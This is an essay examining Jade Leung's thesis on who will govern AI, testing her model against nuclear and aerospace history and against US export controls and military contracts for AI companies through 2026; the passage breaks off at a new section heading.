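# Aerospace, nuclear technology and state control in Jade Leung's "Who will govern artificial intelligence?"

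## What the thesis claims, and why nuclear technology is not one of its cases

*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019) is Jade Leung's doctoral thesis in international relations from the University of Oxford. Leung uses the history of earlier technologies in the United States to predict how government, companies and scientists will contend over artificial intelligence (AI). Her case studies are aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography (the making and breaking of codes). Nuclear technology appears in her table of candidates, but she did not choose it. Leung later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and, in 2025, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jade Leung (engineer)*.

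The thesis takes up a question that scholars of international relations have debated since the 1970s, whether large companies have outgrown governments. One camp held that multinational firms were eroding the state. The other replied that governments had handed over some of their tasks on purpose and could take them back. Leung points to a shift in who pays for research. The U.S. Department of Defense accounted for 40% of the country's spending on research and development in 1987 and for less than 20% in 2013, when companies accounted for over 60%. The government therefore needs technology that it mostly does not pay for. Leung predicts tighter legal limits on AI companies, above all through export controls (rules requiring a government licence before a product or know-how may go to foreigners), although in 2019 it was common to infer that these companies were too powerful to regulate.

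Leung argues that a certain class of technology produces a recognisable pattern of politics, and that AI belongs to this class. She builds a model of the pattern, checks it against the three histories, and then applies it to AI.

### Which technologies count

Economists call a technology general purpose if it spreads across many parts of the economy and keeps giving rise to further inventions, as electricity and computers did. Leung calls such a technology strategic if it can also deliver vast economic value and substantially affect national security. All three properties (generality, economic value and effect on national security) matter to the argument.

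Economic value counts only if developers can capture it directly, because without private gain firms would not be involved. Leung wants to exclude things like transport infrastructure, which may enrich a country in the long run but gives private companies little reason to build it unless the state steps in.

The state gets involved in a technology because of its security relevance. A technology is security-relevant if it could transform a military force, as satellites transformed reconnaissance in the Cold War, or if it could cause serious harm. Leung counts malicious use, accidents and slow "structural" damage as harm. Structural damage occurs, for example, when the stability between rival powers erodes without any single actor intending it.

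Researchers stay involved in a general purpose technology because it keeps opening up new uses that require early-stage research. Being general purpose also tends to make a technology dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military ends, which gives both firms and the state a stake in it.

Leung then adds two conditions about the setting. The country must be a leading technological power, and the technology must be old enough to have run its course from basic research to a mature industry. She takes the United States as the setting for every case. Seven technologies make her list of candidates, with these scores:

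| Technology | Economic value | Security relevance | General purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | High | High | High |
| Cryptography | High | High | High |
| Aerospace technology | High | High | Moderate |
| Nuclear technology | High | High | Low |
| Microprocessors | High | Low | High |
| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Unclear | High |

Leung chose the three technologies that ranked highest in aggregate. Biotechnology and cryptography clearly lead, but the margin for third place is much smaller. Aerospace and nuclear technology have the same scores for economic value and security relevance, and differ only on general purpose nature, where aerospace is rated Moderate and nuclear technology Low. If High counts as 3, Moderate as 2 and Low as 1 (Leung assigns no numbers), aerospace has 8 points, and nuclear technology and microprocessors have 7 each.

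One step on one property is a small margin for deciding which history to study, and Leung doesn't argue for the individual scores in the passage on selection. One could easily justify the higher score for aerospace, because satellites carry communications, navigation and weather data that most other industries use, while reactors and isotopes serve a handful of purposes, chiefly electricity, medicine, ship propulsion and weapons. But someone could also argue that aerospace belongs a step lower, or nuclear technology a step higher, and the table offers no way to settle the disagreement.

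### The three-actor model

The actors are the state (the national government), firms (private companies) and researchers (scientists in academic and non-profit institutions). Each has fixed goals. The state wants to grow the economy, lead militarily and limit the risks. Firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue research, whether for prestige, money or knowledge.

Each actor's means change over time. Leung tracks four kinds of means, and the same one can be a resource for one actor and a constraint on another.

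Research funding comes first from the state, because public funders tolerate more uncertainty than private ones, and then from firms once the commercial prospects are clear. Researchers depend on outside funding throughout, and the conditions attached to it change when the funder does. Innovation capacity, the ability to advance the technology, becomes concentrated in firms as the work shifts from discovery to products. Legislation is a resource that only the state holds, and it becomes more useful as the industry matures, because there are then specific products and institutions for a law to target. Public concern increasingly constrains the state and firms, and researchers can sometimes channel it to gain influence.

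These shifts happen over a life cycle of three phases. In Phase 1, emergence and promise, a series of discoveries makes a new field tractable, and the government funds most of the work, which universities and government laboratories carry out. Phase 2, commercialisation and proliferation, begins as the first companies appear, researchers file more patents and private capital arrives. The market becomes global, other countries catch up with the leader, and the state starts to worry about proliferation. This is the spread of the technology, or of the knowledge and people behind it, to other states and groups. In Phase 3, consolidation and contestation, a few firms come to dominate and their conflicts with the state intensify. A sudden accident or misuse typically marks the start of Phase 3, because the public fear it causes gives legislators the momentum to act.

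Leung defines two actors as having a synergy only when their goals align and one has what the other lacks. They have a conflict only when their goals clash and at least one can hinder the other. She derives seven predictions from these definitions and the shifts above.

| Actors | Predicted relationship | Type | As the technology matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and firms | The state depends on technology that firms make | Synergy | Strengthens |
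| State and firms | The state tries to stop firms from spreading the technology | Conflict | Strengthens |
| State and firms | Firms face a public backlash for selling to the state | Conflict | Strengthens |
| State and researchers | The state supports research | Synergy | Weakens |
| State and researchers | The state tries to stop researchers from spreading knowledge and talent | Conflict | Strengthens |
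| Firms and researchers | Firms support research | Synergy | Strengthens |
| Firms and researchers | Researchers object to what firms do, on ethical and social grounds | Conflict | Strengthens |

Two of these apply only under certain conditions. The backlash over sales to the state arises only where firms are exposed to public scrutiny. The conflict over researchers' knowledge assumes that the researchers work in civilian laboratories, since scientists in national laboratories are less inclined to resist the government that runs them.

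Leung says that she built the model from existing scholarship and "general intuition", and that the three case studies then corroborated it and prompted some refinements. The same histories therefore helped both to shape the model and to test it. This is normal in qualitative work, but it makes a good fit between model and cases weaker evidence than it looks. A history she did not use would be a harder test, and nuclear technology is the obvious one to try.

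### The nuclear record as a test

Leung does not make this comparison, and the test and conclusions that follow are not hers. The working definition of "state control" is also not hers. Here the term means a government's power to decide who may develop, own, sell or export a technology.

By that measure, the American nuclear programme began close to the maximum. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Anyone who already owned some was to receive compensation. The Commission also became the only permitted owner of plants that produced the material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the government's plants under contract, but they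 had to accept frequent inspection and needed permission to subcontract.

Congress did leave room for civilian uses, but under strict conditions. The Commission could license equipment that used atomic energy only after it had reported to the President on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, the President had sent the report to Congress, and Congress had then been in session for ninety days. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissile material. A uranium reactor makes fissile plutonium as it runs, so this condition alone ruled out private nuclear power stations.

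The government also controlled information. Everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power was "restricted data" unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. The U.S. Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, revoked existing ones with compensation, and forbade sharing information on industrial uses with other nations until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now regulates the industry, describes the result as a "virtual Government monopoly".

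Eight years later, the U.S. Congress reversed its position on commercial use and, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, allowed private companies to own and operate reactors under licence. Commercial licences could last up to forty years. Applicants had to meet safety standards and share technical information with the Commission, and companies under foreign ownership or control could not apply. According to the NRC's *History*, this law made commercial nuclear power possible, and the Commission now had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety.

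The government, however, still owned the fuel. A company could own its reactor but paid the government a charge for the enriched uranium inside it. If the reactor produced plutonium, the government owned that too and paid the company a fair price for it. This arrangement lasted ten years. In August 1964 the U.S. Congress, in the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), deleted the finding that title to these materials must remain with the United States. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it the most significant change to the atomic energy laws in a decade. The revised law allowed private ownership but still provided for government control over possession, use and production.

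Parts of nuclear technology's history fit Leung's model. The state paid for early research and relied on companies' skills, at first by having them run state-owned plants. In both Acts, legislators declared defence the "paramount" goal, followed by public welfare and private competition. These goals look much like the ones Leung attributes to the state.

The sequence of controls, however, does not fit the model. In the model, legislation becomes a stronger instrument as an industry matures, and it constrains firms more with each phase. The heaviest restrictions on nuclear technology came first, before an industry existed, and the trend over the next eighteen years was towards loosening. Leung also expects the state to grow more anxious about researchers spreading knowledge as the technology develops, but nuclear secrecy was almost total at the outset, and by 1954 the law's stated purposes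 included declassification and cooperation with other nations. This second mismatch matters less, because Leung assumes civilian laboratories and much nuclear research took place in government ones.

The bigger difficulty is with the start of Phase 2, which Leung identifies by new companies, patents and private investment. Congress closed off or curtailed all three in 1946. In 1954 it also put the transition itself under official control, by requiring the Commission to find in writing that a type of facility was of "practical value" before issuing ordinary commercial licences for it. In Leung's model, commercialisation happens when a technology's economic promise becomes plain, and the state then reacts, but in the nuclear case the state decided when commercialisation could start.

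So does the omission narrow what the thesis can tell us about state control? It does, in two respects.

The first is range, since none of Leung's three cases began with a statute that barred private ownership. She can therefore show how a government gains, or fails to gain, influence over a technology that firms and researchers already hold. She can say much less about how a government relaxes a monopoly, or which powers it keeps when it does. The nuclear laws also contain instruments that barely figure in the model, such as public ownership of a critical input, secrecy by default and a legal condition that must be met before commercial use. Classing them all as "legislation" would put a ban on ownership in the same category as a modest reporting rule.

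The second is a gap that Leung identifies herself. She suggests that governments may fight harder to contain technologies that began in defence than those that began in civilian research, but says her evidence is too thin to test this robustly. Nuclear technology, which came out of a wartime bomb project, would have been an extreme example to set beside aerospace and cryptography. It would have shown what strong containment looks like, though one more case could not have proved the idea.

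The Low score for general purpose nature also seems to rely on hindsight. Leung defines her class by a technology's potential, and in 1946 Congress expected atomic energy to cause "profound changes" in everyday life, while conceding that nobody could yet determine its civilian effects. State control may also have contributed to the low score, since engineers who cannot own the material, see the data or patent the results will find fewer uses for a technology. If so, choosing cases by breadth of use tends to exclude those the state controlled most tightly. But heat, radiation and the cost of shielding probably explain more than the law does. Even in 1946 the law directed the Commission to supply material for research and medicine, and private ownership since 1964 has not made nuclear technology nearly as widely used as the microprocessor.

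The case for leaving nuclear technology out is good. Leung wants to predict the politics of AI, so she needs histories that resemble it. Companies develop AI, largely with private money, and sell it for many different uses. In 1946 the American government already held the plants, the material and most of the expertise, so Congress mainly had to decide what to give up. A government that wanted the same position in AI would have to take it from some of the world's richest companies. Fissile material is also scarce and physical, so inspectors can count it and guards can lock it up. Software and research papers are easy to copy, which makes cryptography a closer parallel. And if breadth of use is part of the definition, nuclear technology arguably does not belong in the class, because it scores Low on breadth.

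That defence works for forecasts about ordinary AI politics, in which firms lead and the state responds. It works less well for how far state control could go, because a government that believes it faces an emergency might take powers like those the US government took over nuclear technology in 1946, whatever AI's origins. On that question, Leung's closest case to nuclear technology is aerospace, where the state was the main early funder and remained a customer the industry could not do without. By her own account, aerospace also departs furthest from her model.

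## How the US government kept control of space technology

Leung's aerospace chapter starts on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The chapter therefore covers space technology rather than early aviation. She dates Phase 1 from 1957 to 1991, Phase 2 from 1992 to 2000 and Phase 3 from 2001 onwards.

Space technology was closely tied to nuclear weapons from the beginning because the same rockets can launch both satellites and warheads. The Soviet Union flew the R-7 as the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile six weeks before the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. In 1958 the American government created NASA for civilian space work and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for military research. About 70% of the satellites launched during the space race were military.

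The US government kept control of space technology through its money, its power to open and close markets, and its power to refuse export licences. It never claimed to own the whole field the way it had claimed fissile material in 1946.

### Money, markets and treaties

Hughes Aircraft spent its own money between 1959 and 1961 to show that a communications satellite could work in an orbit that matches the Earth's rotation. It then persuaded NASA and the Department of Defense to fund the rest, and Syncom 2 reached orbit in July 1963. Satellite companies also needed the military's missiles to launch their satellites, and later needed its business. When Leung wrote, the Department of Defense was still the commercial satellite industry's largest single customer, which gave companies good reason to avoid a fight with the government.

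Congress could also decide who would own an industry. In 1962 it considered three bills on satellite communications. One would have given the system to the existing telecommunications companies and another to the state. The third, which passed, set up a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telecommunications companies and ordinary investors held its shares, the President supervised it, and the State Department guided its dealings with foreign governments. NASA launched COMSAT's satellites at cost.

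COMSAT had an effective monopoly on American participation in international satellite communications. From 1964 it represented the United States in INTELSAT, a consortium of states that ran a single global network. By 1970 INTELSAT had more than 60 member countries. The US government got the network it wanted, with American companies in the lead, without owning any shares in COMSAT.

The government first closed the commercial launch market and then reopened it. The law made NASA's Space Shuttle the sole provider of American civilian launch services, so companies that built single-use rockets had to wind down. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA grounded the fleet. That December, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 254, which ended the Shuttle's monopoly and welcomed commercial launch companies back. Leung attributes the change to the government's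 own need for access to space.

Nuclear weapons also shaped the law of space. On 9 July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. By some estimates, the test destroyed up to a third of the satellites then in orbit. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. That year the UN General Assembly also called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this binding. Ballistic missiles remained legal, since they only pass through space.

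Leung treats these treaties as part of the rapid growth of international space law. She does not discuss Article VI of the 1967 treaty, which makes each government responsible for its private companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A company therefore can't lawfully operate in space without a government's permission.

### The Loral-Hughes affair

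The government and the industry fought openly only once, over export licences. The State Department licenses exports of munitions, meaning goods it presumes to be military, and puts security first. The Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods and weighs security against trade, so exporters usually prefer it.

Lamb's *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2005) describes how the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations loosened the rules on commercial satellites to keep American companies competitive. In 1996 the Clinton administration finished moving satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In August 1993 President Clinton had imposed sanctions on China for sending missile-related technology to Pakistan, but satellite makers lobbied and won exemptions within five months.

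On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed into a village near the Xichang launch site. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Lamb puts the dead and injured at more than a hundred, although Chinese officials at first admitted only six deaths. Before covering more launches, insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm that the fault had been fixed. Loral therefore set up a review committee with engineers from several companies, including Hughes, which had lost satellites on Chinese rockets in 1992 and 1995.

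According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, the committee met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the Chinese received a report before anyone had consulted the State Department.

Accounts differ on what the engineers disclosed. Loral maintained that they had only agreed with China's own finding of a bad solder joint in the guidance system. The Cox Committee, a House committee that investigated the affair, found that they had also pointed to two other possible faults. The Department of Defense thought they had very likely led China to the actual fault, according to an extract from the committee's report in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

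The companies' help mattered because China used versions of the Long March boosters as nuclear missiles. The CIA compared satellite launchers and long-range missiles across eleven categories of technology. Six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. Air Force and Pentagon analysts concluded in 1997 that the companies' help had harmed national security, while the CIA did not find "proliferation concerns". The commander of US forces in the Pacific later said that any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally".

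The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in September 1997. In February 1998 Clinton approved the export of another Loral satellite to China, despite the department's warning that this could damage a prosecution. The affair became a scandal only when the *New York Times* reported it in April. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996, but the department's campaign finance task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced Clinton's decision.

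In autumn 1998 Congress put a clause in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999 that returned satellite licensing to the State Department from 15 March 1999. The act passed before the Cox Committee approved its classified report on 30 December 1998 and issued a public version in May 1999. These dates conflict with the Air Force Research Laboratory's statement that the transfer was a result of the report, and with the order of Leung's account, which describes the committee's conclusions just before the new law. The committee's work may still have added to the pressure on Congress.

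Leung gives the right sums for the settlements but the wrong dates. Loral settled for $20 million on 9 January 2002, not in January 2000. The fine was $14 million, and Loral had to spend at least $6 million on its own export compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million on 5 March 2003, not in December 2002. The State Department had charged them with 123 violations that December. The Congressional Research Service also records a $13 million settlement with Lockheed Martin in June 2000 over a separate Chinese project. Leung does not mention this settlement.

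### Did export rules cause the fall in market share?

Leung writes that the new rules had a "conclusively negative effect" on the industry. As evidence, she reports that American companies' share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999.

Those figures can't support the conclusion. The State Department took over licensing only in March 1999, and a satellite takes several years to go from order to launch, so a fall that was complete by the end of 1999 must have had mostly other causes. The starting figure may also be too high. Issue Number One (2012) cites an industry association's figure of 75% for 1995, although that covers satellite sales rather than components.

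The Air Force Research Laboratory provides better figures. Its team compared the years before the change with a transition period, when either department might have licensed a given satellite, and the years after.

| US share of the world market | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
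| The same, geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Part of the decline had nothing to do with licences. In the late 1990s American companies built large fleets of low-orbit satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks, and the American share was likely to drop once those fleets were in place. When only satellites in geosynchronous orbit are counted, the high orbit that Syncom 2 used, the share fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

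There is also decent evidence that the rules did damage. The study team surveyed 202 space businesses, and export controls made up 58% of the answers about the main barriers to foreign markets. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but it was slow. Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to the rules, about a sixth of the $13.6 billion they sold abroad in those four years. They had an interest in blaming regulation, but foreign competitors evidently saw an opening too, because they advertised products as "ITAR-free", referring to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

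The same companies complained that European governments preferred European suppliers. Lamb also cites unfavourable exchange rates and European policies that promoted local space industries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, the State Department blamed competition and technical faults as well as regulation. Breaking Defense cites an industry estimate that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, but any of these factors can reduce revenue. Export controls probably worsened a decline that would have happened anyway, though it is unclear by how much.

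In April 2012 the Departments of Defense and State sent Congress their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*. The departments concluded that controlling widely available satellites as munitions put American manufacturers at a disadvantage while bringing "no noticeable benefit to national security". Buyers could get equivalent satellites elsewhere, and no other spacefaring country treated all commercial satellites as munitions. The 1998 law had also taken away the President's authority to return satellites to the Commerce Department's control, a restriction that applied to no other dual-use goods. The departments asked Congress to restore that authority.

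In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013, which President Obama signed in January 2013, Congress allowed commercial satellites to return from State Department to Commerce Department licensing. The two departments published new rules in May 2014, and most commercial satellites and their parts moved to Commerce that November. Military satellites and the most capable imaging satellites stayed with the State Department, and the act kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there. Leung's chapter, written five years later, does not cover the act or the new rules.

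### How well the case fits the model

Leung finds four of her seven predicted relationships in aerospace. Three are synergies: the state depends on commercial technology, the state supports research, and firms support research. The fourth is the conflict over exports. She marks the other three conflicts as not relevant: the public backlash against sales to the state, the state's attempts to stop researchers from spreading knowledge, and researchers' ethical objections to what firms do. She concludes that the synergies were strong, the conflicts were limited, and the state prevailed on exports. She argues that this was because firms needed the government as a customer and researchers mostly identified with their employers.

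The evidence supports the synergies well, but the model describes the early funding of rockets better than that of communications satellites. It expects the state to pay for early research in Phase 1 and firms to take over later. Yet Leung reports that in 1959 the major telecommunications companies invested more in space research than NASA did, though she accepts that this was unusual. NASA was then about a year old, and the figure leaves out the Department of Defense, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. The government did fund the early rocket research, much of it at universities. Telephone companies paid for satellite research because they already had a business that satellites could extend.

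Leung's treatment of researchers is harder to defend. She reports that after 1998 the State Department classed fundamental research on satellites as munitions. Lamb quotes an assessment that this covered research the Reagan administration had deliberately exempted, and that exporting any of it now required a munitions licence. Researchers want to work unhindered and the state was hindering them, so this seems to meet Leung's own definition of a conflict, whether or not anyone protested. Her account of Phase 2 has a section on the state and firms but none on the state and researchers, which may be why she overlooked this.

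The US government kept control in the sense defined earlier, because it decided what companies could export and penalized them for breaking the rules. But the government was divided. Lamb describes struggles between the State and Commerce Departments, between Congress and the President, and between people who wanted closer ties with China and people who wanted to contain it. The companies lost when their allies inside the government lost. Sadeh, in *Bureaucratic Politics Run Amok*, likewise blames rivalry among these institutions for rules that harmed trade without achieving their security aims.

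Leung says the state wanted economic growth and military leadership, but its victory served neither goal well. Lamb found that American military satellite programmes were becoming more dependent on foreign suppliers for some parts and services, and argued that the export rules damaged national security to the extent that they added to this dependence. After fifteen years, the government gave up much of the control it had won. Leung's summary table shows this conflict growing stronger as the technology matures, but the return to Commerce licensing suggests the opposite, at least outside trade with China.

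### Dependence on SpaceX

The synergy between the state and firms kept growing until it began to limit the government's choices. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, owed much of its early stability to a NASA contract to develop cargo transport to the International Space Station. By 2025, NASA and the military relied on it heavily. In April of that year, the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of the 54 launches in its main contracts for national security missions, and the rest to United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin.

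Two months later, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were vital to the Department of Defense and NASA.

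Boeing was supposed to provide a second spacecraft, but after trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA decided the next flight would carry only cargo. In February 2026 NASA sent its next crew to the station on another Dragon. The government can still refuse SpaceX a launch licence or an export licence. But if it grounded Dragon, it would have to buy seats on Russian rockets, as it did from 2011 to 2020.

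## The predictions for AI and what has happened since

When Leung finished her thesis in July 2019, she placed AI in Phase 2, commercialisation and proliferation, so her predictions concern a Phase 3 that had not yet begun. Phase 1 had run from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2012. From the 1960s to the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency paid for most American AI research, but universities did much of the work, and companies later took over the funding.

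| Prediction | Reasoning | Basis in Leung's three case studies |
|---|---|---|
| The law constrains AI companies more tightly | Rivalry with China and public concern push the government to act | Governments turned to legislation once companies led the technology |
| Companies come under more pressure to serve defence | The military needs technology that companies make | The state came to depend on commercial products |
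| Some companies refuse military work and others sell willingly | Companies differ in how exposed they are to public opinion | Some firms cared less about criticism than others |
| Researchers lose influence | Companies pay for the research and build up their own capacity | Researchers' influence faded as the technologies matured |
| State control grows, through tools such as export controls | The government wants to keep AI from its adversaries | Governments used export controls prominently |

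Leung calls her predictions "conservative by design" because they extend old patterns and leave out exceptional events. She was arguing against the belief that AI companies were too powerful to regulate, and also against the view that their employees could stop projects they thought unethical.

### Export controls on chips and software

In November 2018 the Commerce Department announced that it might control exports of "emerging technologies", and AI had the longest entry on its list. Leung treated this as a first step and expected more controls to follow, along with objections from companies and scientists. She also expected the controls to work poorly on software, because in her cryptography case study American export controls had failed to stop encryption programs from spreading abroad.

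A month after Leung submitted the thesis, *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) argued that export controls on AI would mostly be a mistake. According to the paper, a control works only if the countries imposing it dominate the market and officials can physically stop the product from leaving. But the United States had a clear monopoly on few components of AI, and anyone can send an algorithm over the internet. Controls would also cost companies sales. Rules against foreigners working on AI could drive away researchers, since foreign nationals were more than half of the country's top AI talent.

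Their one exception was controls on the equipment and expertise for making AI chips, which could plausibly work because a small number of democracies still had an edge in both.

This forecast was the most exact in either work. According to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, the Biden administration banned exports of high-performance AI chips and some chip-making tools to China in October 2022. In January 2023 it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own chip-making equipment, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to advanced memory chips. The controls relied on the market position that Leung and her co-authors had identified and on cooperation from allies.

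But the US government also withdrew some controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export restrictions on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a ban on sending the weights of the most powerful models to countries such as China and Russia, and strict rules on where else companies could store them. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it had been in force long enough to show much about its effects. The administration also reversed some of the chip controls that year, and Phenomenal World (2025) quotes security experts and former officials who called this "a strategic misstep".

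Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a theory that fits such reversals better. Governments want companies to innovate quickly but also want to control what they make, and strict control slows innovation. Rapid technological change favours light rules, while great-power rivalry favours control. Officials are never satisfied for long, so they keep changing course. Over several decades of work on autonomous weapons, the United States moved from collaborating with companies to soft regulation, then to building its own capacity, and then to hard regulation. The record since 2022 looks more like the swings Johansen and Kruck expect than the trend Leung expects, although the theory covers shifts over years and can't explain a reversal within weeks.

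### The models that Commerce withdrew

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

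The government had considered asking for more. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed 90 days of access and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by switching off the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).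 Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted. It was under pressure from the administration, but no one had sent it an order. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection to making such vetting the "long-term default".

These events are the best evidence for Leung's prediction about state control. For 18 days the Commerce Department stopped one of the leading AI companies from selling its newest products to anyone. It also used the instrument Leung had named. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied partly on a provision about emerging technologies in the *Export Control Reform Act* of 2018. Leung had cited a notice that the department issued to carry out the same provision.

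But the legal basis was weak. Commerce used a type of letter meant to notify one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence. It cited a regulation on military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners, and Commerce did not explain what military use it wanted to prevent. Someone who sends a question to Fable also receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access alone did not count as receiving a technology.

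Commerce's rules exempt finished programs from the restriction on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on many of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation, but as the Harvard Law Review points out, it is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

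The episode also exposed a gap in the 2019 argument by Leung and colleagues that software is too easy to copy for export controls to work well. Fable and Mythos run on servers that Anthropic controls, so customers never have a copy, and Anthropic could cut them all off. The argument still holds for models with published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, which leaves the government only certain chokepoints. Domestic law may not help much either. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating these models.

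### Tighter law or more discretion?

Leung predicted that the "legislative environment" would constrain companies more. Taken literally, the prediction has done poorly at the national level. On the day Trump signed the order, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that neither the race between AI companies nor the race between the United States and China was meaningfully regulated. This was an overstatement, given the chip controls, but Congress had done little to limit the companies. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but in Leung's model only the national government counts as the state.

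The federal constraints came mainly from the executive branch. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing in the June order without a statute, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. Commerce then achieved something similar to mandatory licensing for two models with a single letter. In the aerospace case, Congress took licensing decisions away from the President. In 2026, by contrast, the executive branch stretched powers that Congress had granted in 2018, so the law changed much less than the companies' position did.

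It is still unclear which rules apply. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret, and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) could not establish which models the framework covered. A company that doesn't know the rules has good reason to ask officials before it releases anything, which gives them influence they would not have under a published rule that limited their power.

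Companies also don't necessarily oppose government control in principle. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attacks the June action as arbitrary licensing after the fact, but notes that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Leung's model predicts conflict only where goals clash. Here the government and Anthropic partly agreed on the goal but disagreed about the procedure.

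### Military contracts

Leung's prediction about defence came true, but the companies didn't divide as she expected. She thought most of those selling AI to the military would be companies with little public exposure or a history of defence contracts, while a few well-known companies might refuse on principle. Her examples of sellers included BAE Systems, Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton, which had an $886 million contract. The start-up Anduril had also joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after Google decided to leave.

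By 2025 the best-known AI companies were selling to the military too. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped that promise in February 2025. That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

The biggest dispute was over Anthropic's terms of sale, which barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The government tried to punish a company that was already selling to it, which is strong evidence for the prediction of more pressure.

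Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, points out that the export restrictions followed this quarrel and that Commerce never explained them to Anthropic. Retaliation is a reasonable suspicion but unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon.

### What staff protests changed

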